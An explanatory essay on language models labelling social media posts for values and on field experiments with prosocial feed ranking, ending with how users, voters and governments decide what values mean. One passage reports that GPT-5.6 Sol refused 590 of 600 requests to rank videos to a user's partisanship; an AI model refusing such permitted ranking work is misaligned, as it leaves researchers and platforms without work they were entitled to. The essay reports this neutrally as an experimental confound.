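The human labels for checking GPT-4o came from *Whose Values?*, a study in which Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) trained 1,079 Americans to rate posts for the same 19 values. On average, GPT-4o's ratings were 0.95 points away from the mean human rating, while a single person's were 1.07 points away from the mean of the other people's ratings. This doesn't show that the model is better than a person at recognising values, because most posts express few of the 19 values and so most ratings are close to zero. Judging by the average ratings in the study, software that gave every post 0 for every value would have been only about 0.8 points away from the mean human rating.

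A more demanding test is whether two raters put the 19 values in the same order for a given post. Epstein and colleagues compared each person's order with several others:

| Compared with one person's ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.17 |
| Another person | 0.20 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.29 |
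| The trained model, adjusted to that person | 0.33 |

All the figures are low, partly because so many ratings are zero that changing one by a single point can move a value many places in the ranking. The differences between the rows are more informative. The trained model's ratings matched people's ratings more closely than people's ratings matched each other, but so did a simple average. A person's rating depends on the post and that person's quirks, and averaging removes much of the effect of the quirks. A model can therefore match people's ratings better than individual raters do by predicting the average, without detecting anything in the post that they missed.

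The adjusted model adds each rater's quirks back in, using their answers to 25 questions about posts that had divided earlier raters. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. A model that learns this about someone will match their labels better, but the improvement comes from knowing more about the rater, not the post.

Some disagreements between raters have no obvious right answer. When a professional American football player publicly thanked a primary-school teacher, one rater saw a post about thanking the people who inspire us and another saw a post about the player's success. One person saw a warning about a solar storm as a helpful act, while another was reminded of the beauty of the northern lights. Epstein and colleagues conclude that a post doesn't always have a single true label, even when the raters have had the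 same training.

### Recognising a value, or the way people talk about it

A model that agrees with human raters can predict their labels, but it may do so by recognising either the value itself or the language that usually goes with it. Both give much the same result on ordinary posts, so researchers need to test models on posts whose wording is a poor guide to the value. For example, "How kind of you to finally reply" is a rebuke, although it contains the word "kind", while "Spare room free for anyone flooded out, no charge" is a kind offer that contains no word for kindness. A model that rated the rebuke as more caring than the offer would have learned how people talk about kindness rather than how to recognise it.

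Current models would probably pass a test this easy, since they handle sarcasm well. Harder versions would use posts like the calm attack on the courts, which contain no hostile language and require the reader to know why the proposal is undemocratic. GPT-4 agreed poorly with the researchers on undemocratic practices, which suggests that it would have struggled with these posts. The researchers' codebook may partly explain the poor agreement, because it counted emotion as a sign of such practices.

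Even a model that recognises perfectly when a post expresses a value may not identify which posts promote that value in readers. One of the two hand-labelled examples in the *Value Alignment* prompt describes a dead child and civilians shot while carrying white flags. The researchers gave it 6 for caring, and the writer clearly cares. But people who read the post may come away frightened or wanting revenge, and a user who asked for more caring may not have expected reports of killings. Jia and colleagues asked what a post would promote, but their answers and GPT-4's were only guesses from the text. Measuring what a post promotes requires showing it to people and testing how they change.

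### Instructions instead of weights

Ghasemian and colleagues gave language models more freedom by having them rank YouTube's suggestions directly, rather than rate posts for a formula to combine. For each list, a model received summaries of ten videos a person had watched and of 30 that YouTube suggested next. The data covered 9,848 viewing sessions by 97 Americans. The main results concern sessions where people had watched mostly right-leaning videos, because there were too few left-leaning ones.

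One prompt asked the model only to match the person's recent viewing. A second, socially aimed prompt also asked for legitimate, fact-based views from across the political spectrum, and told the model not to promote conspiratorial or extremist videos or well-known misinformation. The table shows how often a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above one that was neither. This happened 48% of the time in YouTube's own order.

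| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match recent viewing | 61% | 50% | 62% |
| Match viewing, with social aims | 43% | 24% | 29% |

Adding a few sentences to the prompt changed the lists a lot. They matched people's viewing less closely than the lists from the first prompt, but at least as closely as YouTube's order did. Their top videos covered a wider political range than under the first prompt, though not measurably wider than YouTube's.

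The experiment's weak point is its definition of an extreme video, which relied on GPT-4o-mini's labels. When people checked a sample, their final judgement was that only 62% of the videos it had flagged were conspiratorial or extreme. Agreement between two human annotators was only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance. The experiment therefore shows that the models demoted videos that another language model had labelled extreme, but it is weaker evidence that they demoted videos that were actually extreme.

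The social prompt also doesn't specify how much relevance to give up for a wider range of views, so the model has to decide. Ghasemian and colleagues studied a similar hidden choice, using the prompt without social aims. They gave the models invented viewing histories on a single topic from one political extreme, then had them rank videos on the same topic from the opposite extreme against videos on other topics from the same side. On abortion and immigration, the models followed the topic, even though this meant recommending the other side's videos. On elections they tended to follow partisanship, although it wasn't in the prompt. When all the videos were on one topic, every model favoured the same side as the viewing history.

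Ghasemian and colleagues suggest that topic is a weaker guide for election videos because they overlap with other subjects. But a simpler method that compares the videos' embeddings still followed topic for elections. The researchers say their experiments identify which cue a model follows but not what produces the weighting. The experiments also can't fully separate a model's ranking ability from restrictions its makers have built in. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests when a prompt explicitly asked it to match a user's partisanship, and similar restrictions may explain why it didn't promote extreme videos under the first prompt. An engineer can look up the weight on topic in a weighted sum, but with a prompt has to find it by experiment for each subject, and again whenever the company changes models.

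### Does this refute the claim that no finite rules suffice?

Given a short prompt, a language model can now sort posts that no practical list of rules would cover. This fits McDowell's view of moral knowledge in one respect. The instruction "do not promote extremist content" does not specify which videos are extremist. The model can apply it only because it has learned from an enormous amount of text how people use the word "extremist", much as people rely on a shared background when they follow a rule.

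Language models create a problem for critics of codification. Once training ends, a model is a finite set of numbers and a fixed procedure for using them. If it kept agreeing with good judges in new and strange cases, then a finite rule would be enough, even though nobody could read the rule or explain a verdict by citing it. When critics asked for the rule, they used to receive only a crude draft, but they now have a serious candidate to test.

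No study has yet properly tested whether language models can recognise values that rules cannot state. The existing studies mostly used ordinary posts, while the argument that rules are incomplete concerns unusual ones. They also measured models' agreement with raters who often disagreed with each other, so a mismatch could be the model's mistake or the rater's. A fair test would need a value on which careful judges agree after discussion, and cases chosen for their difficulty. If a model passed, incompleteness would be much less of a practical worry for that value, while repeated failures despite better prompts and models would support McDowell.

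Passing would still leave people with several choices to make. Jia and colleagues chose anti-democratic attitudes over other threats to democracy, and chose to count emotion as a warning sign. The researchers behind the sliders chose Schwartz's list. Bernstein and colleagues themselves accept that a measure never fully matches the value it stands for, and that a system can exploit the difference. The wording and language of the instructions may also matter. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, treat the model, the prompt and the language of the instructions as things to compare when labelling Schwartz's values in posts that aren't in English. A platform could make the same comparison before launch by ranking one set of posts with several reasonable prompts and counting how many of the top 20 change.

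## Do feeds ranked for a social aim achieve it?

Language models can label hostile posts well enough to reorder a feed, but reading a less hostile feed every day may not make people like their political opponents more. To test whether it does, researchers have to randomly assign users to the new feed or an ordinary one and ask both groups the same questions. Several teams have done this on real platforms around American elections.

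### How the experiments differ

Around the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta tested four changes to Facebook and Instagram. They sorted posts by time in one experiment, showed fewer reshared posts in another and removed political adverts in a third. In the fourth, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), they showed people less from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes depended on a post's content.

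In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did look at what posts said. A language model checked each political post for the eight anti-democratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used on their imitation network, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. They didn't need X's cooperation because 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged the feed before it appeared on screen. For some volunteers, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. For others, it added hostile posts that matched their politics. The experiment lasted ten days, but the extension changed feeds only during the last seven.

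Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three such feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One favoured posts likely to get engagement, and one sorted posts by time. The third, a "diversified" feed, ranked political posts lower if they were toxic or came from very frequent posters, and ranked constructive ones higher.

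The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the most ambitious of these projects, began as a competition ("prosocial" means intended to help others). Its call for entries, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), offered $60,000 in prizes and a test on real users. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the results in a paper also titled *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to a control group or to one of five algorithms, which altered their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds through a browser extension. Three of the algorithms had won the competition, and the researchers chose the other two. Those two used classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which paid part of the cost.

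The project ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but three of the algorithms started only in October, and the last survey took place in mid-January.

| Experiment | People | Time with the new feed before the last survey | Compared with | Survey measure of polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | X's own feed | Warmth towards the other party |
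| Bluesky | 2,000 | Up to 8 weeks | Other feeds the researchers built | How much people think the parties dislike each other |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | 9,386 | About 3 to 4 months | The platforms' own feeds | Gap in warmth between the parties, and comfort with having friends in each |

### How five algorithms codified their aims

Two of the Challenge's algorithms used Perspective, Jigsaw's widely used set of classifiers for online comments. Perspective began as a detector of toxic comments, but Jigsaw has added classifiers for qualities it associates with bridging. These classifiers assess the text itself, whereas Community Notes checks whether people who usually disagree both approve of a note.

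The *Uprank Bridging* algorithm ranked posts and comments by the average of their scores for reasoning, personal stories, affinity (shared interests or outlooks), compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* started from the same average and subtracted a sixth of the scores for fearmongering and stereotyping, an eighteenth of those for moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation, and an eighth of those for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

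Suppose a tenant posts angrily that a landlord ignored a gas leak. The post's six constructive scores average 0.45, but it also gets 0.9 for moral outrage, 0.6 for fearmongering, and 0.4 each for toxicity and insults. Deductions of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 leave it with 0.20. A post thanking a neighbour, with an average of 0.40 and no deductions, would rank below the tenant's post under the first algorithm and above it under the second. Neither algorithm takes into account whether the landlord really ignored the leak.

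The researchers planned to include a classifier for nuance, which scored 0.88 on test comments, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In use it mostly detected long comments, so they removed it. They also dropped the classifiers for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language, which flagged too many constructive posts.

*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of a user's feed with posts meant to upset assumptions about the two parties. GPT-4o chose these from several hundred accounts, pages and forums, guided by examples such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African-Americans, or Texas producing more solar energy than California. The algorithm also used posts that the user would probably disagree with, from sources they usually agreed with. It screened out posts that GPT-4o rated as outrage-bait, conspiratorial, too pessimistic or strongly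 partisan. Team members set the cutoffs by labelling examples.

*Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that Republicans and Democrats might both like. GPT-4o-mini rated how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average member of each party would find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the lower rating became the post's score. A post rated 3 and 4 therefore qualified, but one rated 5 and 2 did not. The team did not systematically check the model's estimates of what partisans would approve of.

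*Add News* inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, considered reliable. A quarter of the selection came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The algorithm then picked stories similar to what the user had been seeing, and these made up at most 15% of the user's daily posts. Accuracy was judged by outlet, and nobody checked individual stories.

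### What the algorithms changed

The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group's answers changed compared with the control group's. A dagger marks results that would arise by chance less than one time in 20 if the algorithm had no effect.

| Algorithm | Affective polarisation | Trust in people generally | User experience | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0.041 |
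| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | 0.097† | −0.016 | −0.028 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | 0.041 | −0.064† | −0.019 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | 0.078 | −0.010 | −0.019 |
| Add News | −0.044† | 0.068 | −0.068† | −0.089 |
| All five together | −0.027† | 0.062† | −0.038† | −0.024 |

Together, the algorithms lowered affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is a very small effect. A randomly chosen person from the treated groups would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the algorithms had no effect. On the feeling thermometer, the average gap between the parties was about 40 degrees, and it narrowed by 1.5 degrees.

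The researchers measured user experience by asking about meaningful connections, useful information, upsetting experiences and content that seemed bad for the world. User experience got slightly worse overall, mainly because of the two algorithms that added news and challenged stereotypes. The researchers found no measurable effect on well-being, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it.

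The fall in polarisation may be a false positive, since these become more likely as researchers test more outcomes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, an early plan for the study, specified a correction to the main results for the number of outcomes tested, but the published significance levels do not appear to include one. With a standard correction for eight survey outcomes, the decline in user experience would still be significant, but the fall in polarisation would not.

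That correction is strict, and polarisation was a reasonable outcome to examine, since four of the five algorithms aimed to reduce it. All five estimates also point the same way, but this adds less support than five independent results would, because every algorithm was compared with the same control group and a quirk in that group would shift all the estimates together. The effect is probably real, but it needs to be replicated. Many people also dropped out, and only 3,739 completed the last survey, when the researchers had hoped for up to 12,000. They found no sign that any algorithm had led more people to drop out than the control feed did.

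### Did people use the platforms less?

Stray and colleagues report that the algorithms reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.20 minutes, and increased daily use of X by 0.32 minutes. These are changes of roughly 7 to 11%, since people averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 2 on Reddit in the browser the researchers could monitor.

The figures are supposed to cover all five algorithms, but they are almost identical to the estimates for the two Perspective algorithms alone. Those two started a month before the others, and the researchers matched the control group to that earlier date, which probably explains why the other three had no influence on the result. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.13 on X. *Diverse Approval* reduced use of X by half a minute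 a day.

This problem doesn't change the main conclusion, because four of the five algorithms had positive estimates for X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's feed may not be the best one even for its own business, so a change that helps society need not hurt the company. Nobody knows why people spent more time on X and less on Facebook. A company would also want to know whether the extra time would last for years, since Facebook found that quality terms reduced activity at first and increased it later.

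### Did credible news leave people better informed?

*Add News* is the closest the Challenge came to testing accuracy as an aim, because its designers wanted to increase people's knowledge of public affairs. It had the largest estimated effect on polarisation of the five, but it did not measurably improve news knowledge. The plausible range for the change in quiz scores runs from a fall of 0.22 standard deviations to a rise of 0.04, so any improvement must have been very small.

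The quiz showed people five recent political headlines, some of which the researchers had falsified, and asked which events had happened. One real headline said that Kamala Harris would appoint a Republican to her cabinet, and a false one said that she had vowed to ban fracking. The questions came from the top stories on Google News, which people could easily have heard about elsewhere. The algorithm also matched stories to each user's interests, so a football fan may have received accurate reports about football that did not help with questions about Congress. The quiz had only five headlines, half as many as the early plan had proposed, so one lucky guess makes a big difference to someone's score.

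Across all five algorithms, Republicans' quiz scores fell by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group, while Democrats' scores hardly changed. This was one of two dozen comparisons between subgroups, so the result may be due to chance, but a team that wants to make feeds more accurate should test for it again.

True stories can create mistaken beliefs, and a longer quiz would still miss them. *Add News* could have put a story like the *Chicago Tribune*'s about the doctor in more feeds. Questions about vaccine risks, crime rates or the number of immigrants would test these beliefs better.

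### How the results compare

About one post in ten in the volunteers' feeds was hostile by Piccardi and colleagues' definition before the experiment changed them. The researchers' extension removed 91% of these posts from view for one group, whose warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees compared with people whose feeds had not changed. Adding hostile posts lowered warmth by 2.5 degrees. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling through the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Neither change measurably affected time spent, likes or reposts.

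The extension moved down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day in one group and added only 11 in the other, yet the effects were about the same size. Perhaps the first few hostile posts of the day have most of the effect. The estimates are also very uncertain. The plausible range for the calmer feed's effect is 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, so the true effect could be much smaller than the hostile feed's, or larger.

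Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, and suggest that the finding may be replicable. But the 1.5 degrees is how much the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed, while the 2.1 degrees is the change in warmth towards opponents alone. In the Challenge, people seemed to become slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own, by about the same amount, and either change alone could be due to chance. If each accounted for half of the 1.5 degrees, warmth towards opponents rose by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the 2.1 degrees.

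In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with sorting by time. Its users also came to think that their network was more hostile to the other party, which doesn't necessarily mean that they disliked that party more themselves. The feed also made them worse at judging how acceptable other users found toxic posts, though the university's two accounts give opposite directions for the error. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic and outraged posts, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

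That last result seems to conflict with the Challenge, where user experience got worse. However, the Bluesky researchers built their own engagement feed, which may have been less enjoyable than one a large company has refined for years. The Challenge algorithm most like the diversified feed, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, did not measurably worsen people's experience either. The two algorithms that did worsen it inserted posts from sources users had not chosen to follow.

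None of the Meta experiments had a measurable effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which switching X users between the ordinary feed and a chronological one had no effect on affective polarisation. Sorting by time did reduce animosity on Jia and colleagues' imitation network, but it replaced a feed sorted by raw likes, comments and shares. Facebook's ordinary feed, by contrast, already penalised low-quality posts.

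*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement of its results, says the Meta studies most likely found no effect on polarisation because they tested different algorithms. The overall pattern fits this explanation, since the experiments that changed polarisation mostly selected posts for their content, and those that ignored content had no effect on it. But the distinction isn't perfect, because *Add News* selected posts by outlet and topic. The experiments also took place in different years and on different platforms. A direct test would compare both kinds of ranking change on the same users.

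### Why might the effects be so small?

The simplest explanation is that the Challenge changed only a little of what people saw. Its extension worked in a desktop browser, while most people use social media on their phones. Participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in that browser, yet more than half said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media. For that group, the algorithms controlled perhaps a tenth or less of their usual scrolling. Piccardi and colleagues told their volunteers to use X daily in a browser, and the volunteers averaged 44 minutes a day.

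Inaccurate classifiers may also have reduced the effect. If *Diverse Approval* often mispredicted what Republicans or Democrats like, it was replacing political posts with others that weren't much better at appealing to both parties. Today's models would probably make fewer such mistakes than the 2024 models did.

Feeds may also matter less than many people think. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarisation as one of three common misperceptions. The gap between Americans' feelings towards the two parties has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so much of the growth came before social media feeds existed. If families, television and politicians cause most of the polarisation, even an excellent ranking system would make only a modest difference.

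The results on X give some support to this last explanation. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts from feeds that people used for a substantial part of the day, and warmth still rose by only about 2 degrees on a 100-point scale. But a week is a short time to change how someone feels about millions of people. An experiment that changed feeds on phones for several months could show whether the effect was small because the treatment was weak or because feeds play only a small role.

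Both research teams describe their effects as equal to reversing about three years of rising polarisation. The arithmetic is right (1.5 degrees at 0.6 a year is two and a half years), but the comparison makes the effects sound more lasting than anyone has shown. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, and nobody knows how long the change lasted.

### Would a platform get larger effects?

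The Challenge's researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopts their algorithms. A platform could also change feeds on phones. People who became less polarised might then share less polarising posts, which would affect their friends. Journalists and politicians might also write more constructively if this got them a larger audience. The researchers add that an algorithm can run indefinitely, whereas a single conversation or video reduces polarisation by an average of 5.4 degrees at first, but the effect wears off.

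The experiment could not test most of this prediction, because the treated users were scattered among millions of others and no politician had a reason to write differently for them. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, a Polish party reportedly made its posts more negative to suit the new system, which suggests that authors would respond to a new ranking. But they could raise their Perspective scores without becoming more constructive, by adding a personal story and a few respectful phrases to the same attack. The Challenge tested its classifiers before anyone had a reason to game them, so its results don't show that the scores would keep tracking constructive discussion once authors' audiences depended on them.

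Some of the researchers are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps. People will be able to choose a prosocial feed and keep it on their phones. Their continued use could show whether the effects last, but people who choose such a feed may already differ from those who don't, so the team would need to assign some users to it at random.

### The measures of success are proxies too

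A feeling thermometer is a proxy for tolerance, just as a like is a proxy for enjoyment. Experimenters must choose among many possible measures, partly because people will answer only so many questions. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a lecture about the project, Budak (2026) discussed the difficulty of constructing outcome measures and the reliance on toxicity scores.

The polarisation index illustrates the first difficulty. The early plan listed the thermometer as a main outcome and comfort with having friends in the other party as a secondary one. The final index combined the two, and the researchers acknowledge that their registered plan did not specify exactly how. The result for the index is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the result for each part alone is not. Combining related questions is a sensible way to reduce noise, and the researchers disclosed what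 they did, but if they had used only the thermometer, they would have had to report that the fall in polarisation might be due to chance.

The choice also affects what counts as success. Affective polarisation fell slightly in the Challenge, but support for partisan violence did not measurably change. Many people care about polarisation because they fear violence or the decline of democracy, but political scientists disagree about how closely either is linked to dislike of the other party. A platform that aimed to prevent violence could not count the Challenge's algorithms as a success on this evidence.

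Toxicity scores are most misleading when a system uses them both to rank posts and to judge the result. According to the plan in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* for the Bluesky study, the diversified feed would use Perspective to rank toxic political posts lower. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) nevertheless describes the fall in toxic content as happening without any instruction to moderate content. One referee had warned that measuring the mix of posts in a feed was "almost like a manipulation check", a test of whether the algorithm did what it was designed to do. The researchers replied that nobody had measured how far engagement feeds amplify a broader range of moral and emotional posts. That justifies comparing the engagement feed with the chronological one, but lower toxicity in the diversified feed was still the expected result.

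The Challenge's researchers also plan to report the average toxicity of the posts that people saw. If they measure it with Perspective, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* should do well even if Perspective's classifiers mistake justified anger for abuse. People could instead rate a random sample of posts from each feed without knowing which algorithm had selected them. If they found both feeds equally unpleasant, the algorithm would have lowered the toxicity score without improving what people read.

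## Who decides what a value means when people disagree?

People who compare two feeds without knowing which algorithm produced them may still disagree about which is better, and no amount of information would resolve some of these disagreements. For example, some people think a tolerant feed would hide cartoons that mock a religion, while others think tolerance means that believers put up with the cartoons. A survey can estimate how many users hold each view, and a larger survey can estimate it more precisely, but no survey can determine which meaning the feed should use.

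Somebody therefore has to decide. It could be each user, the groups the ranking affects, or the state. A platform can also try to avoid the decision by sorting posts by time.

### Letting each user decide

Large platforms have begun to let people describe what they want to see. According to Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026), Facebook users can now add or remove topics in the system's estimate of their interests, and can type requests to a chatbot in plain language. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. Instagram, which Meta also owns, lets users edit a list of topics that its software has generated from their activity. Instagram first tested the list on short videos in October 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026 (Hutchinson, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm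 to the main feed*, 2026).

The follow-up questions can show whether someone who chose "Not interested" dislikes the topic, dislikes the author or has already seen the post. But topics are different from values. Users can remove politics from their list, but that doesn't make the remaining posts fairer or more accurate.

The chatbot is more flexible. Someone could ask it for "political posts that are fair to both sides", but Meta's software would then have to determine which posts are fair. Similarly, research prototypes let users set weights on values with sliders, but a model still determines what those values mean in each case. For people who never open the settings, the feed still depends on what they have clicked.

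Controls can change public debate only if many people use them. If one user in ten asked for calmer political posts, authors could still reach the other nine with angry ones, so they would have little reason to write differently. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, is introducing a simpler choice, between personalised recommendations and posts from accounts the user follows. She concedes that most people will keep the recommendations, according to a column by the economist Sinclair Davidson that First Principles Policy (2026) quotes in *Duty of choice*. Platforms could test this forecast by publishing how many people change their settings and how many later change them back.

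Individual choice works well for values that mainly concern the user, such as entertainment. It also settles part of the dispute over the cartoons, because people who find them offensive can ask not to see them. It doesn't help when a post harms someone other than its reader. If a false rumour accuses a religious minority of a crime, its members can remove the rumour from their own feeds, but their neighbours will still read it. Similarly, a parent who asks for more posts against vaccination can put at risk babies who are too young to be vaccinated.

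### Letting affected groups vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to involve everyone with a stake in an algorithm. They worked with a service that transports donated food to organisations that need it. Somebody has to choose which organisation receives each donation. Choosing the nearest one saves volunteers time, but a more distant one may serve poorer people, so efficiency can conflict with fairness.

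In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers, lists the participants as three of the service's employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, and software used the answers to model that person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings into a recommendation.

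It combines them with a Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Suppose that a donation could go to a pantry, a shelter or a school, and that the 23 models rank them as follows (these preferences are invented):

| Voters | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
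|---|---|---|---|
| 6 donors and 6 volunteers | Pantry | Shelter | School |
| 8 recipients | School | Shelter | Pantry |
| 3 employees | Shelter | School | Pantry |

The totals are:

pantry: 12 × 2 = 24

shelter: (12 × 1) + (8 × 1) + (3 × 2) = 26

school: (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 19

The shelter wins, although 12 of the 23 voters put the pantry first. A Borda count resembles bridging in that it favours options that few people rank last. A well-known flaw of the method is that removing a losing option can change the winner. If the school's fridge breaks and the school drops out, the pantry beats the shelter by 12 votes to 11, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either. A feed that used a Borda count would have the same problem, because the filter that picks the candidate posts could change which of them comes first.

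The count also can't determine how many votes each group should have. With one vote per person, the eight recipients have 35% of the votes. If the four groups have equal shares, the recipients have 25%. Someone must choose between these rules before the voting starts, and people who disagree about fairness may disagree about this too.

*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that the process improved both the fairness of how decisions were made and the way the food was distributed. These results are encouraging for a decision previously left to a few employees. But 23 people is a small group, and someone who trusts their own model may still object when the others outvote it.

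*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes the more basic criticism that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Its main case is software that assigns pupils to schools. Parents can rank the schools on offer, for example, but a ranking can't express the view that all of them need more money. Similarly, models that vote on posts could choose between two posts about a local election, but their votes couldn't express a wish for better local reporting. People can raise such points in a discussion, and may change their minds after hearing from others.

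The method would also be harder to apply to a feed. The food service makes one kind of decision, and it knows who is affected. A large platform would need a random sample of the public, including people who don't use it, and models that could predict what those people would think of millions of unfamiliar posts. Even with perfect predictions, voting could endanger minorities, as bridging scores can. Protecting them would require a limit on what the majority may decide, and a vote by that majority is a poor way to set it.

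### Letting the state decide

Governments can set limits that bind every platform. Rules on recommender systems became law in both the European Union and China in 2022, and both sets refer to the good of society.

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess at least once a year whether their services create certain risks, including "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and must consider the part their recommenders play. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable steps against the risks they find, such as changing a recommender. The Act doesn't define civic discourse or specify how to measure it.

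China's *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* came into force in March 2022. Article 6 requires companies to uphold a "mainstream value orientation" and spread "positive energy". Article 11 requires them to promote this kind of content in prominent places such as home screens, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows, but the rules contain no formula for identifying it.

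| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must do | Assess and reduce risks to society | Promote content with the approved orientation |
| Who checks | Independent auditors and the European Commission | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies |
| What companies must submit | Risk assessments and audit reports | For services that can influence public opinion, an entry in a register of algorithms, with a self-assessment |
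| Penalties | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Warnings, suspension of updates and fines of up to 100,000 yuan for some breaches, with other laws covering the rest |
| What users can choose | A version that doesn't rely on profiling them | To switch off personalised recommendations |

Supporters of the European approach can argue that it suits a value nobody can define precisely. A video app and a search engine may affect elections in different ways, and each company can look for the likely effects of its own service. Companies also can't game an official score for civic discourse, because there isn't one. The weakness is that each company makes the first assessment of itself and can choose measures on which it does well. Auditors can check whether a company did what it said, but they have no agreed standard for how much harm to public debate is too much.

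The first fine under the Act shows which duties are easiest to enforce. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its archive of adverts and its failure to give researchers access to data. An inspector can check each of these directly. To punish a company for damaging civic discourse, the Commission would have to show that the damage was real and that the recommender had contributed to it. Researchers have found such effects hard to measure, even in large experiments.

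One advantage of China's approach is that the government openly takes responsibility for the choice. Its defenders can fairly say that no voter or public body chose the values that engagement-based feeds promote. The rules also forbid designs that encourage addiction and let users delete the labels that a system has attached to them. But the government decides what counts as mainstream, and its critics have no free press or competitive elections in which to challenge its decision. An accurate report of official corruption may well fail a test of "positive energy". Since companies can't be sure where the limits are, they have good reason to hide anything doubtful.

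Both governments have left the value undefined, so whoever interprets the rules decides what it means. European companies can contest the Commission's interpretation in independent courts, and journalists can criticise both sides. These checks make mistakes easier to expose and reverse, though they don't guarantee that the interpretation is correct.

Vague standards cause disputes in democracies too. On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires companies to reduce foreseeable harms, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) compares the Act with the European law. The American ambassador said that "vaguely defined" harms would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and the opposition leader promised to repeal the Act if his party wins in 2028.

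One of these disputes was about what a value means. The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), released in September, listed material that promotes "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" as harmful to children. Read broadly, this might cover an argument against quotas for women in parliament. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the definition changed before the bill passed, and that Wells said the law was not about "disagreeing with feminism" but about protecting children from material that promotes hatred and violence.

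The draft would also have let the minister add new kinds of harmful material. The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026) reports that the government gave up this power after a Senate committee suggested changes. Parliament had not found a definition that everyone accepted, but opponents had seen the wording, objected and got some of it changed. Users of a feed rarely get that chance when a company revises its ranking formula.

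### Sorting by time

The Australian law also includes a plan that seems to avoid specifying any value. In *My feed, My Way*, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells promised that platforms would ask every user to choose a default feed. Users can keep personalised recommendations or see posts from the friends and creators they follow. Albanese said the plan was about giving control to people, not government.

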